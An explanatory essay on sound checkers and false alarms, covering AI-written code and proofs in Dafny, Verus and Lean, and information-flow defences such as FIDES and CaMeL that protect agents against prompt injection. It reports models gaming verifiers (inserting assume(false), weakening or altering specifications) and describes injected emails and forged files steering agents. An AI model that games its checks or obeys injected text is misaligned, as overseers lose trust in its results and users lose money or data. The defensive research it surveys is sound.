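1. List them all. Astrée's report contains the ones that users entered as directives. Add the stand-in functions, the rewritten assembly code and every alarm that someone dismissed by hand.
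2. Write next to each fact what supports it, such as a data sheet or the wiring of a switch, and who can confirm it.
3. Remove one fact at a time and rerun the analysis. If no alarm comes back, leave the fact out. With runs of six hours, testing 20 facts takes five days of computing but little of anyone's attention.
4. Where possible, replace the fact with something the analyser can prove. If the program itself limits a switch reading to 7, nobody has to promise that the switch has only eight positions.
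5. Compare the remaining facts with recordings from tests. A reading outside the declared range refutes the fact, though a thousand readings inside it don't prove it.
6. Note which events would make each fact doubtful, such as a new sensor or a longer flight, and give the list to the people who decide on such changes.

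## Checks on code and proofs written by AI

Language models now write programs, and sometimes proofs that the programs are correct. A sound checker works the same way on this output as on code written by people, and its false rejections waste correct work in both cases. The examples of Astrée and Rust's borrow checker suggest when people can remove such rejections by tuning.

### Five conditions for tuning a checker

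Both projects depended on five things:

1. The property was exact. Astrée looks for a fixed list of run-time errors and the borrow checker enforces a written rule, so people could settle whether a given alarm was false.
2. The programs formed a stable family. A domain for the filters in one Airbus program also worked on the next. Rust programs vary much more, so Rust's developers concentrated on common patterns.
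3. Some examples were almost certainly correct, like the control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error.
4. People could trace an alarm to its cause, as the Airbus engineers did when they followed an overflow warning back to the macro SYNC.
5. Someone could change the checker. The Airbus engineers ran out of settings on two programs, and both times Astrée's developers altered the analyser.

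These conditions help people to find and remove imprecision, but they don't make a checker sound.

### Proof checkers, verifiers and compilers

Lean is a proof assistant, like Coq. Its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts essentially any complete, correct proof unless it runs out of time or memory, so it needs almost no tuning. The hard part is finding the proof, and a failed search doesn't show that the program is wrong.

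Program verifiers do part of the search themselves. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. The author states what the inputs must satisfy after the word `requires` and what the result must satisfy after `ensures`. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the code meets this specification. It can fail on correct code, as in this Dafny example:

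```
method Count(n: int) returns (x: int)
    requires n >= 0
    ensures x == n
{
    x := 0;
    while x < n
    { x := x + 1; }
}
```

Dafny rejects this program because it can infer that x < n is false when the loop ends, but can't rule out that x is larger than n. If the author adds the annotation `invariant x <= n` to the loop, Dafny checks that this holds before and after every iteration, concludes that x equals n when the loop ends, and accepts the program. The annotation is a hint, because a wrong one can only make Dafny reject the program.

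Automatic analysers and compilers don't accept proofs from a program's author, so if Rust's borrow checker rejects a correct program, the author has to rewrite it. Language models seem to manage this well on short programs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. GPT-5.5's programs compiled and passed every test on 97.5% of the problems, so the compiler rejected at most 2.5% of them. However, the reference solutions have a median length of only 33 lines, and programs that short probably put few demands on the borrow checker.

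AI-written code meets some of the five conditions easily. Each problem in this benchmark comes with code that an online judge accepted and a proof that Verus accepted, so there are many examples of correct code. Verifiers also report the line or statement they could not prove. But AI-written code has no natural family, because people ask models for all kinds of programs. The property is exact only after someone writes a specification, and specifications are often wrong.

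Researchers can change these checkers, but most leave them alone and let the model try again. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) is an exception. It uses a sound verifier to check a model's reasoning about whether two pieces of code are equivalent. In 3 of 20 cases the model was right, but the verifier could not confirm it because its analysis was incomplete. The paper proposes giving the verifier a richer vocabulary for describing code, much as Astrée's designers added new domains.

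### Success rates by language

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing both code and proofs for more than 2,000 specifications in each of three languages. The models had five attempts per task, or ten on a set about arithmetic with very large numbers, and saw the error messages from the previous attempt. The tasks differed somewhat between languages, so *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three.

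| Tasks solved | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| 2025 benchmark, at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| 77 algorithms, 2026 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Lean came last both times. Dafny's solver finds much of the proof automatically, whereas in Lean the author has to write it. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics, and note that five rounds of feedback are few compared with what a person writing Lean gets.

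These scores are already out of date. By October 2026, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that coding agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 software-verification tasks in Lean. On a set of 782 Dafny programs that lack only their annotations, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025, and Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7% in *AxDafny*.

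Larger programs are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects, each with several modules and sometimes more than a hundred specifications. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, had 90 minutes per project to write the code and all the proofs. It proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants.

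### Wrong code or a missing proof

A model can fail a task by writing wrong code, or by writing correct code without a proof that the tool accepts. Only the second kind of failure resembles a false alarm. None of these benchmarks counts the two kinds separately when the model writes the code itself. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when a model writes the specification, code and proof together, it is often unclear which one caused the failure.

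In one of the tasks set by Xie and colleagues, the model receives code already known to be correct, along with its specification, and only has to add the proof. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.8% of the problems at the first try, so 86% of these correct programs remained unverified after one attempt.

Not all of the 86% were proofs that Verus failed to follow. Syntax errors were the largest group of failures for every model. In another 36% of GPT-5.5's failures, the model had changed the specification or the code, which the rules forbid. Still, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the descriptions for 97.5% of the problems but produced a complete verified program for only 6.8%, which suggests that most of its failures came from the specification or the proof.

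### Rewriting the output instead of the checker

The Airbus engineers could test only one or two repairs a day, but a language model can revise its own work within minutes. *VeruSteer* (2026) describes the usual loop. Verus checks a program and returns error messages, a model revises the program in response to one of them, and Verus checks it again. The loop repeats until Verus accepts the program or the budget runs out.

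The error messages help a great deal. Xie and colleagues compared ten independent attempts with ten rounds of repair on 200 problems, and Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, later tried a newer model on the same benchmark:

| Model and tool | Problems | Attempts allowed | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Verus | 200 | 10 independent | 20.5% |
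| GPT-5.5, Verus | 200 | 10 rounds of repair | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus | 50 with the longest reference proofs | 1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus | the same 50 | 10 rounds of repair | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Lean | all 1,007 in an earlier version | 40 official checks | 100% |

In the Lean run, the tool translated each program into Lean and turned its specification into one or more theorems, 1,325 in all. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 tried only the ones it failed to prove. This run also proved every theorem, at a recorded cost of $643, which excludes some sessions that had no cost record.

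Serbanuta and colleagues sell the tool they tested. Several things also made the task easier. The agents could run Lean as often as they liked between official checks. Verus proofs for the same programs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them, although no Lean versions existed. Most importantly, every problem in the benchmark was known to have a proof. When Xie and colleagues built it, they screened out 2,294 problems, mostly because Verus did not support the features or data structures involved. Of the 1,360 problems they then attempted, they dropped 354 that neither an agent nor an expert could verify in about 40 minutes. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show that a model could verify ordinary code.

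More attempts don't help every model. Zhao and colleagues found that repair tripled Gemini 3's success rate in Dafny, while the open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving. In contrast, *WybeCoder* (2026) reports success rates that kept rising as the budget grew by several orders of magnitude.

A model that writes its own code can also make that code easier to verify. The code generator at Airbus did this by keeping programs in a narrow style. Ye and colleagues found five runs in which an agent had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. In those five runs the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms.

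Letting agents write their own code did not help overall. Across all agents and projects, 13 projects were complete only when the agent wrote the code, and 17 only when the code was supplied. The agents usually settled on their code early and, when a proof got stuck, kept working on the proof instead of changing the code.

Specifications can also lead a model to write slow code. When Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 a formal specification as well as the description, 42 of its 1,006 programs timed out, whereas timeouts were negligible with the description alone. A specification might say that no pair of numbers in a list has some property, and models tended to turn such statements directly into code that checks every pair.

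### Why repeated attempts need a sound check

A model that revises its output until a check accepts it will also find the check's gaps. Suppose a filter, such as a classifier or a second language model, misses 1% of bad outputs. The probability that it catches all of 100 independent bad outputs is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A sound check lets none through, unless the checker itself has a bug.

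False rejections are much less harmful here, because they only cost more attempts. Suppose the filter accepts every correct output, while a sound check wrongly rejects half of them. In both cases the model tries until something passes:

| Attempts that are correct | Filter: chance that the accepted output is wrong | Sound check: average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 8% | 20 |
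| 1% | 50% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 2,000 |

The filter works well on easy tasks. On hard tasks, most of the outputs it accepts may be wrong, because the AI makes many bad attempts for each good one. The sound check takes a lot of compute on hard tasks, but it never accepts a wrong output.

Real attempts are not independent. If a model keeps making the same mistake, 100 attempts may be little more likely than one to get a faulty program accepted. If it learns from each rejection, it may succeed much sooner. The sound check can also do worse than the table shows, because it may reject every program written in a certain style, however often the model tries.

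A sound check protects people only if the model also cannot change what is being checked. Bursuc and colleagues list ways to cheat, such as inserting `assume(false)`, which makes Dafny or Verus accept anything after it, or replacing the required result with `true`. Of the specifications that the best agent did not prove in tests by Ye and colleagues, graders rejected 14% because the agent had tried to cheat.

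The defence is to keep the theorem statement unchanged and let the model write only the proof. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem to match the original byte for byte, allowed no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and checked every proof again in a clean copy of the project. Anyone can recheck such a proof from its file, whereas rechecking a verdict from Verus requires running Verus again.

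### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to verified code is that a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the result be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Xie and colleagues describe a case that also involves a false rejection. The task was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and to return −1 twice if the number was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code, but its specification required only that the result have two entries. Verus accepted the program, but it would also have accepted one that always returned 0 and 0. GPT-5.5 wrote a much better specification, but Verus rejected its program because the proof made too little use of the list being sorted. Comparing the models by acceptance rate alone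 would favour Claude Opus 4.7.

Experts get this task wrong too. The benchmark's specification for the problem at first allowed −9 and −8 as an answer. During validation, 132 of the 1,006 specifications needed correction, and the finished ones may still contain errors.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how misleading an acceptance rate can be. They ran an earlier system for writing verified Python on 164 simple tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` condition on the result, and only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The 1.9% is a harsh measure, since a condition written directly in the program can also be good. About 95% of the accepted programs had no condition on the result, so Dafny had not proved their results correct.

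The same researchers' system requires every component to refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from faulty tests. On the second set, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) had specifications that also passed the researchers' checks. The others might be correct, but their proofs do not establish it.

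Models make this worse when they write the specification while looking at faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that accepted incorrect programs. In more than half of these cases, the program had misled the model, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. The remaining specifications were too weak.

### How people can check a specification

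One answer to the objection is to test the specification. Xie and colleagues turned specifications into runnable programs and gave them outputs known to be wrong. If a specification accepts a wrong output, it is too weak. This exposed 60 faulty specifications, including the one that allowed −9 and −8. The method worked on 85% of the benchmark, and people had to review the rest, which included a larger share of the hard problems. Passing the tests doesn't prove a specification complete, because the wrong outputs are only a sample.

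Simple automatic checks can quickly find a missing or obviously empty specification, but these can be a small share of failures. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small model and classed only 4 as trivial specifications. In another 60 the specification was too weak, and the remaining 51 could not be verified.

A specification can also be impossible to satisfy, in which case the checker rejects every program and looks too strict. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible or contradicts another, which uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot detect specifications that are too weak.

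Some errors come from unstated assumptions. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) found that 79.8% of the programs its verifier accepted were correct. Most of the others worked only under an extra condition, for example that a certain user account already existed. The verifier lists these conditions, much as Astrée lists its trusted facts, so a person can reject the unreasonable ones.

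People can skip the proof but still have to read the specification, so this may save less work than it seems. In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, the median proof has 94 lines, but the median specification has 26, almost as many as the median program's 33. Two experts reviewed each problem, taking about seven minutes per problem on average. They disagreed at first on 21 of the 152 specifications that the automatic tests couldn't handle.

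Much of this work is unnecessary for properties that are the same for every program. Nobody has to write a new specification before Astrée checks for division by zero or the borrow checker examines a reference, and correcting the general rule benefits every user of the tool. Even the Dafny programs with no specification of their results were partly protected, because Dafny still checked that they would finish and that each operation was well defined.

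## Checks on AI actions and on plain-language answers

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to read email or transfer money. Its actions are harder to check than a program or a proof, because whether an action is right usually depends on what the user wanted. But the source of the information behind an action is one property that developers can state exactly.

### Labels that follow the data

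Agents often read text written by strangers, which may contain instructions. If an email tells an agent to forward the user's mail to an outside address, the agent may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A filter can look for suspicious wording, while information-flow control tracks where the data came from, regardless of its wording.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called FIDES. It labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

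Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy lets the agent make a payment only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

This property is exact, which meets the first of the five conditions for tuning a checker. The check is sound for direct flows of data if the labels cover every such flow, much as an interval covers every value a variable can take. This coverage also makes it imprecise. A language model processes all its input together, and nobody can yet trace exactly which parts shaped the output, so the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels become useless.

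If the model reads an untrusted email, ignores it, and then does what the user asked, the system still treats the action as untrusted and blocks it. This is strictly a false alarm, because no untrusted data influenced the action. Such cases are not rare. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12 to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output.

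### An email assistant with coarse and fine labels

Costa and colleagues describe several tasks for an office assistant. In one, a user, here called Ann, asks it to send her last three emails to Ben as a chat message.

With coarse labelling, the whole conversation has one label. The conversation starts out trusted because it contains only Ann's request. It becomes untrusted when the assistant reads the emails, which strangers may have written. The system then blocks the assistant's attempt to send the message and every later action that requires trusted data, even if Ann asks for something unrelated to the emails.

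FIDES uses finer labels. It stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name:

```
read_emails(number=3)                  // result stored as #emails
send_message(to=Ben, message=#emails)
```

The model chooses the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails, so both choices are trusted. Only the message text is untrusted, which the policy allows. This removes the false alarm without weakening the guarantee, because a stranger's email still cannot influence what the assistant does or who it writes to.

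Other requests are harder:

| Ann's request | One label for the conversation | Untrusted text kept in variables |
|---|---|---|
| Send three emails to Ben | blocked | allowed |
| Summarise them and send the summary | blocked | allowed |
| Add a meeting if an email asks for one | blocked | allowed only under a looser policy |
| Do whatever the emails ask | blocked | blocked |

For the summary, FIDES passes the emails to a second, quarantined model that cannot call any tools, and stores the model's answer in another variable. An email could still cause this model to write an empty summary. The guarantee covers the assistant's choice of action but not the quality of the text.

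The assistant has to find out whether an email asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues propose restricting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and letting the assistant see it. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, but a stranger can now decide whether the assistant adds an entry to Ann's calendar. The proposal lets the assistant complete the task by loosening the rule rather than by making the analysis more precise.

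In the last request, the emails do determine the actions. The system correctly blocks those actions under its rule even if every email is harmless, just as Rust's borrow checker correctly rejects a change to a borrowed list that has spare capacity. Better labelling can't make this task pass, so it can run only if Ann vouches for the emails or the policy changes.

Finer labels also help with confidentiality. Suppose Ann and Ben may read one email, and Ann, Ben and Cleo may read another. If both emails share a single label, the system refuses to send Cleo the one she is allowed to read. Giving each email its own label lets the system send it to her.

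Fine-grained labels are sound only if the system can correctly identify the source of each piece of text, as an email program can. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels separate items in an agent's memory. One item may draw on several sources, so the software has to work out which sources support it. An attacker can write text that obscures the boundaries between sources, and the item may then get too weak a label. *AgentKernel* describes a single label for the whole session as sound but unusable, and accepts some loss of soundness to gain precision.

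### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 goals for attackers. They compared it with a basic agent that has one label per conversation. Both used GPT-4o, and the table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
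|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no check | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with check | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no check | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with check | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The check stopped the basic agent from completing most of its banking and Slack tasks. It blocked far fewer of FIDES's tasks, but even without the check FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic agent, partly because GPT-4o confused the variables. Under the check, FIDES outperformed the basic agent by an average of 16% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, compared with 8% with GPT-4o. Travel was an exception, since many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway.

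After excluding attacks that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent and 21 on FIDES when neither used the check. With the check, there were none on either.

They also read the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o. Most failures were intended, for example in banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Many of the lost tasks broke the rule, so the percentages above overstate the false alarms.

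FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot pass directly into a place where outsiders can see it. Someone who watches which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid nearly every public action after the agent has read a secret. They also assume that the user's request, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are correct. If an administrator marks a shared folder as trusted although outsiders can write to it, FIDES will let the outsiders' text trigger payments without warning.

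CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and applies the policy at each tool call. Because the program exists before any untrusted text arrives, that text cannot add a step to it.

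Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results as almost no successful attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted version completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. Without policies, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 of 48 with the other. With policies, it completed 18 of 48 with each model.

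Developers of competing systems did both reruns, and adapting someone else's software can make it perform worse. But the results agree, and the basic agent in the FIDES tests lost tasks in the same way, so the policies probably do prevent CaMeL from completing many tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that fewer tasks will be lost as models get better at planning and writing code.

CaMeL also has no soundness proof. Garby and colleagues found cases where its interpreter failed to track a label, so its strong results on a benchmark of attacks do not show that it is sound.

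### Recovering lost tasks

Telling the agent the rules is an easy improvement. FIDES doesn't show its planning model the policy, so the model may read untrusted text it doesn't need and then have its next action blocked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which uses the same enforcement as FIDES but shows the planning model the labels and policies. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for an agent with one label per conversation. Like a partitioning directive in Astrée, the added information is a hint. It changes which plan the model proposes, but FIDES's enforcement still checks every step.

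PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the successful tasks), though it completed slightly fewer tasks. If the user overlooks a malicious line in an email they have endorsed, the agent can act on it without asking again.

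Garby and colleagues separate these two kinds of repair especially clearly. They wrote a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change any trusted result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that runs the agent. They also built an agent in this language, RANDORI, and tested it on the same banking tasks.

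RANDORI's model writes a program for each task and often needs several tries. An error message from a failed try may contain untrusted data, which would make every later version of the program untrusted too. RANDORI therefore tests each version in a simulated bank where all the data is trusted, and runs the program on the real accounts only once it works. The model can therefore retry without weakening the guarantee.

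Its other repair does weaken the guarantee. The model may write endorsements into the program, but only before it sees any outside data. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsements and 30 without. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsements, RANDORI blocks this payment and legitimate ones too.

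With only 16 tasks, these completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The security figure is also weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the agent's program would never contain, so it would fail even without the labels.

Other systems check the program before running it. *SPA* (2026) checks the whole plan, adding the label of each condition to everything inside its branch, which covers the indirect influence that FIDES leaves out. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has agents write their actions in a restricted form of Scala, whose compiler rejects code whose access it cannot track. The check on actions becomes a check on code again, and it produces false rejections much like those of Rust's borrow checker.

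Developers can also reduce false alarms by splitting the work between several agents, so that a label on one agent's data doesn't affect the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without real language models. In one test, five agents made 20 tool calls, four of which brought in sensitive data. The share of calls marked sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when all messages passed through a central agent than when agents messaged each other directly. This was because the central agent picked up every label. Using more agents, or giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, also helped.

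Even the best arrangement did not stop labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to lower them. *APPA* (2026) lets a blocked call proceed only after one of a fixed list of steps, such as a ruling by an authorised person or an approved transformation of the data. A reviewer then at least knows where the guarantee depends on someone's judgement.

### Measuring influence

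A more precise analysis would drop the label of any input that did not influence the output. Siddiqui and colleagues developed one careful way to do this, which Costa and colleagues describe. Software estimates which messages influenced the model's answer, and the model then answers again with only those messages as input. If the estimate is wrong, the new answer may be worse, but its label is still nearly right, because the omitted messages can affect the answer only through the choice of what to leave out.

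Dropping a label without a second answer is riskier. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tracker that estimates influence from the agent's behaviour. On 400 test scenarios, it raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 real flows, while FIDES raised 106 and missed 92. These figures come from a competitor of FIDES, and some of the flows FIDES missed were indirect ones that its guarantee does not cover. Still, FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of the 140 scenarios with no real flow of untrusted data, so its precision has plenty of room to improve.

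*GIF* (2026) measures how much a small change to an input would shift the model's output, and treats a large shift as a flow. But Xu and colleagues point out that such a measure can fail when the model is very confident. If an email settles a yes-or-no question beyond doubt, small changes to the email don't change the answer, even though the answer depends entirely on it.

Xu and colleagues instead look at attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier words to produce the next one. They prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through the attention the model gives that input. This doesn't give a sound way to drop labels, because models give every input a little attention, and an input that gets very little can still decide the answer. Their tool, Sightline, therefore uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to limit how often it misses a real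 flow.

In a simplified version, there are 999 examples of inputs known to have influenced the output, each with a score for how strongly the model seems to have used it. The cut-off is the tenth-lowest score, and the tool drops the label of any input that scores lower. Now a new input arrives that really does influence the output. If it comes from the same population as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the chance of a miss is

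10 / 1,000 = 1%.

This holds however good or bad the scores are. Better scores only let the tool drop more unnecessary labels. With a limit of 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9 to 65.6% of false ones, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack succeeded.

The 1% is an average over programs like those in the examples, so a tool could meet it and still miss every real flow in one program out of a hundred. The calculation also fails if new inputs differ from the old ones, and attackers have good reason to make them differ. Sightline's guarantee is therefore useful for finding data flows in ordinary software, but it is much weaker than a sound check when the input comes from an attacker.

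### Translating answers into logic

A chatbot's answer in plain English has no exact property to check until someone translates it into a formal language. Suppose a company's rules allow parental leave after 12 months of employment. A chatbot tells someone who has worked there for 14 months that they may take leave. A language model translates this into logic, with m for months worked and L for "may take leave":

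- rule: if m ≥ 12, then L
- fact: m = 14
- claim: L

A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then confirms that the claim follows. This step can be fully sound.

But suppose the next paragraph of the rules limits leave to permanent staff, and the translation leaves this out. If a temporary worker asks, the solver still confirms the wrong answer. *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (2024) noted that the correctness of such a system depends critically on the translation.

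The translation also causes false rejections. If the same quantity becomes "months worked" in the rule and "length of service" in the answer, the solver can't connect the two and rejects a correct answer. Engineers can fix such errors much as they would tune an analyser, because the company's rules are a stable set of texts and the solver shows which statement it could not derive. Correcting the vocabulary makes the check more precise, but its soundness still depends on the translation.

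Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks take a similar approach, comparing a chatbot's answers with rules drawn from a company's documents. Amazon advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy when it released the service in August 2025. As with BugLens and EVIDENT, accuracy doesn't measure how many errors get through. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A checker with 99% accuracy misjudges ten answers, and if all ten are wrong answers that it passed, it has missed a fifth of the 50.

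Bayless and other Amazon researchers reported a more useful figure in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). Their system translates an answer several times and compares the translations. Its "soundness" was over 99% in their tests, meaning that it very rarely confirmed an answer that did not follow from the rules. This measured rate does not prove that the system will never confirm such an answer.

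Repeating the translation helps only if the translators make different mistakes. *HyperLogic* (2026), which presents a set of Chinese reasoning problems, used independent translations by two models, several rounds of auditing and human experts, but still warns that the translators may have misread a problem in the same way.

### Classifiers with few wrongful refusals

Many AI companies use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous requests or answers. A classifier gives each text a score, and the developers choose the score above which the system refuses. The classifier has no written rule to satisfy.

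Wrongful refusals have become much rarer. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers guarding its model Claude raised the share of refused ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. The two figures measure slightly different things, but both are far below the false-alarm rates of general-purpose program analysers.

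Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests get through. Developers can estimate that by attacking the classifier, but they have no proof that it catches every dangerous request, comparable to the proof that an interval contains every possible value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows how missed attacks and false alarms can trade off in a learned check for manipulated web pages. The check raised few false alarms when it looked for a narrow kind of attack, but it missed other attacks. Expanding it to more kinds of attack disrupted many harmless tasks. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got past 12 defences that relied on training or prompts.

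A refusal rate also mixes justified and wrongful refusals. *TACT-Bench* (2026) separates them for two guards that monitor an agent's tool calls, each tested on 1,242 runs without an attack. Tool-Guard intervened in 32 runs and blocked only calls that the task did not authorise. Policy-Guard intervened in 307 runs. It delayed 175 authorised calls until the agent completed a step such as asking for confirmation, and never approved another 147. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 runs (8.1% of the total), 100 of which failed.

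### Can anyone prove that an action is harmless?

Information-flow checks trace where data came from but don't determine whether an action will hurt anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a much broader kind of proof with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier establishes that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

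According to the proposal, the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overestimate the range of possible effects. This is close to the soundness condition for a transfer function, with the real world in place of a C program. A designer can prove that a transfer function covers every result because the C standard and the processor's manual define what an instruction can do, but nobody has a comparable definition of what can happen in a hospital.

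Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a model. Andrew Dickson argues in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof covers only a symbolic description of the world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to describe well enough. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model can predict well and still be unsafe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the execution of an action.

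Overestimating the possible effects protects the guarantee, but it brings back false alarms. Suppose an AI system chooses drug doses. If the world model allows every patient to react badly to every drug, no dose passes the check. If the model contains only the known reactions, ordinary doses pass, but the proof doesn't cover a patient with an unknown reaction. Astrée's designers could prove that a narrower range was still wide enough, whereas the narrower range of drug reactions is a medical claim taken on trust.

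The specification has a similar problem. "No dose exceeds the listed maximum" is exact but covers only one way to hurt a patient, while "No patient comes to harm" covers them all but can't be verified until someone defines harm. Weak specifications already cause trouble for code, where the desired result is much easier to state.

The proposal partly answers this by allowing an incomplete world model, because the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. A model for an infusion pump can leave out most of the hospital. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm, calculated over several possible world models, so the designers don't have to claim that one model is exactly right. They still have to claim that the set of models and the probabilities are good enough, which the verifier can't check.

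*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems could learn models suitable for proofs. It cites research in which the error of a learned, simplified model can be measured, and methods that guarantee safe improvements to an agent's behaviour. These results make the proposal more plausible for limited settings, but they are still separate parts of what the paper calls a vision. A model's error may also be larger in a new situation than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

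RANDORI's machine-checked proof has roughly the form described in the 2024 proposal, on a very small scale. The "world" is a program that passes labelled data between tools, and the specification mentions only labels, so both can be defined exactly. The two attacks that succeeded against RANDORI show the limit of this approach. An honest bill and a forged one have the same label, so blocking only the forged one would require a way to determine which payment is harmful.
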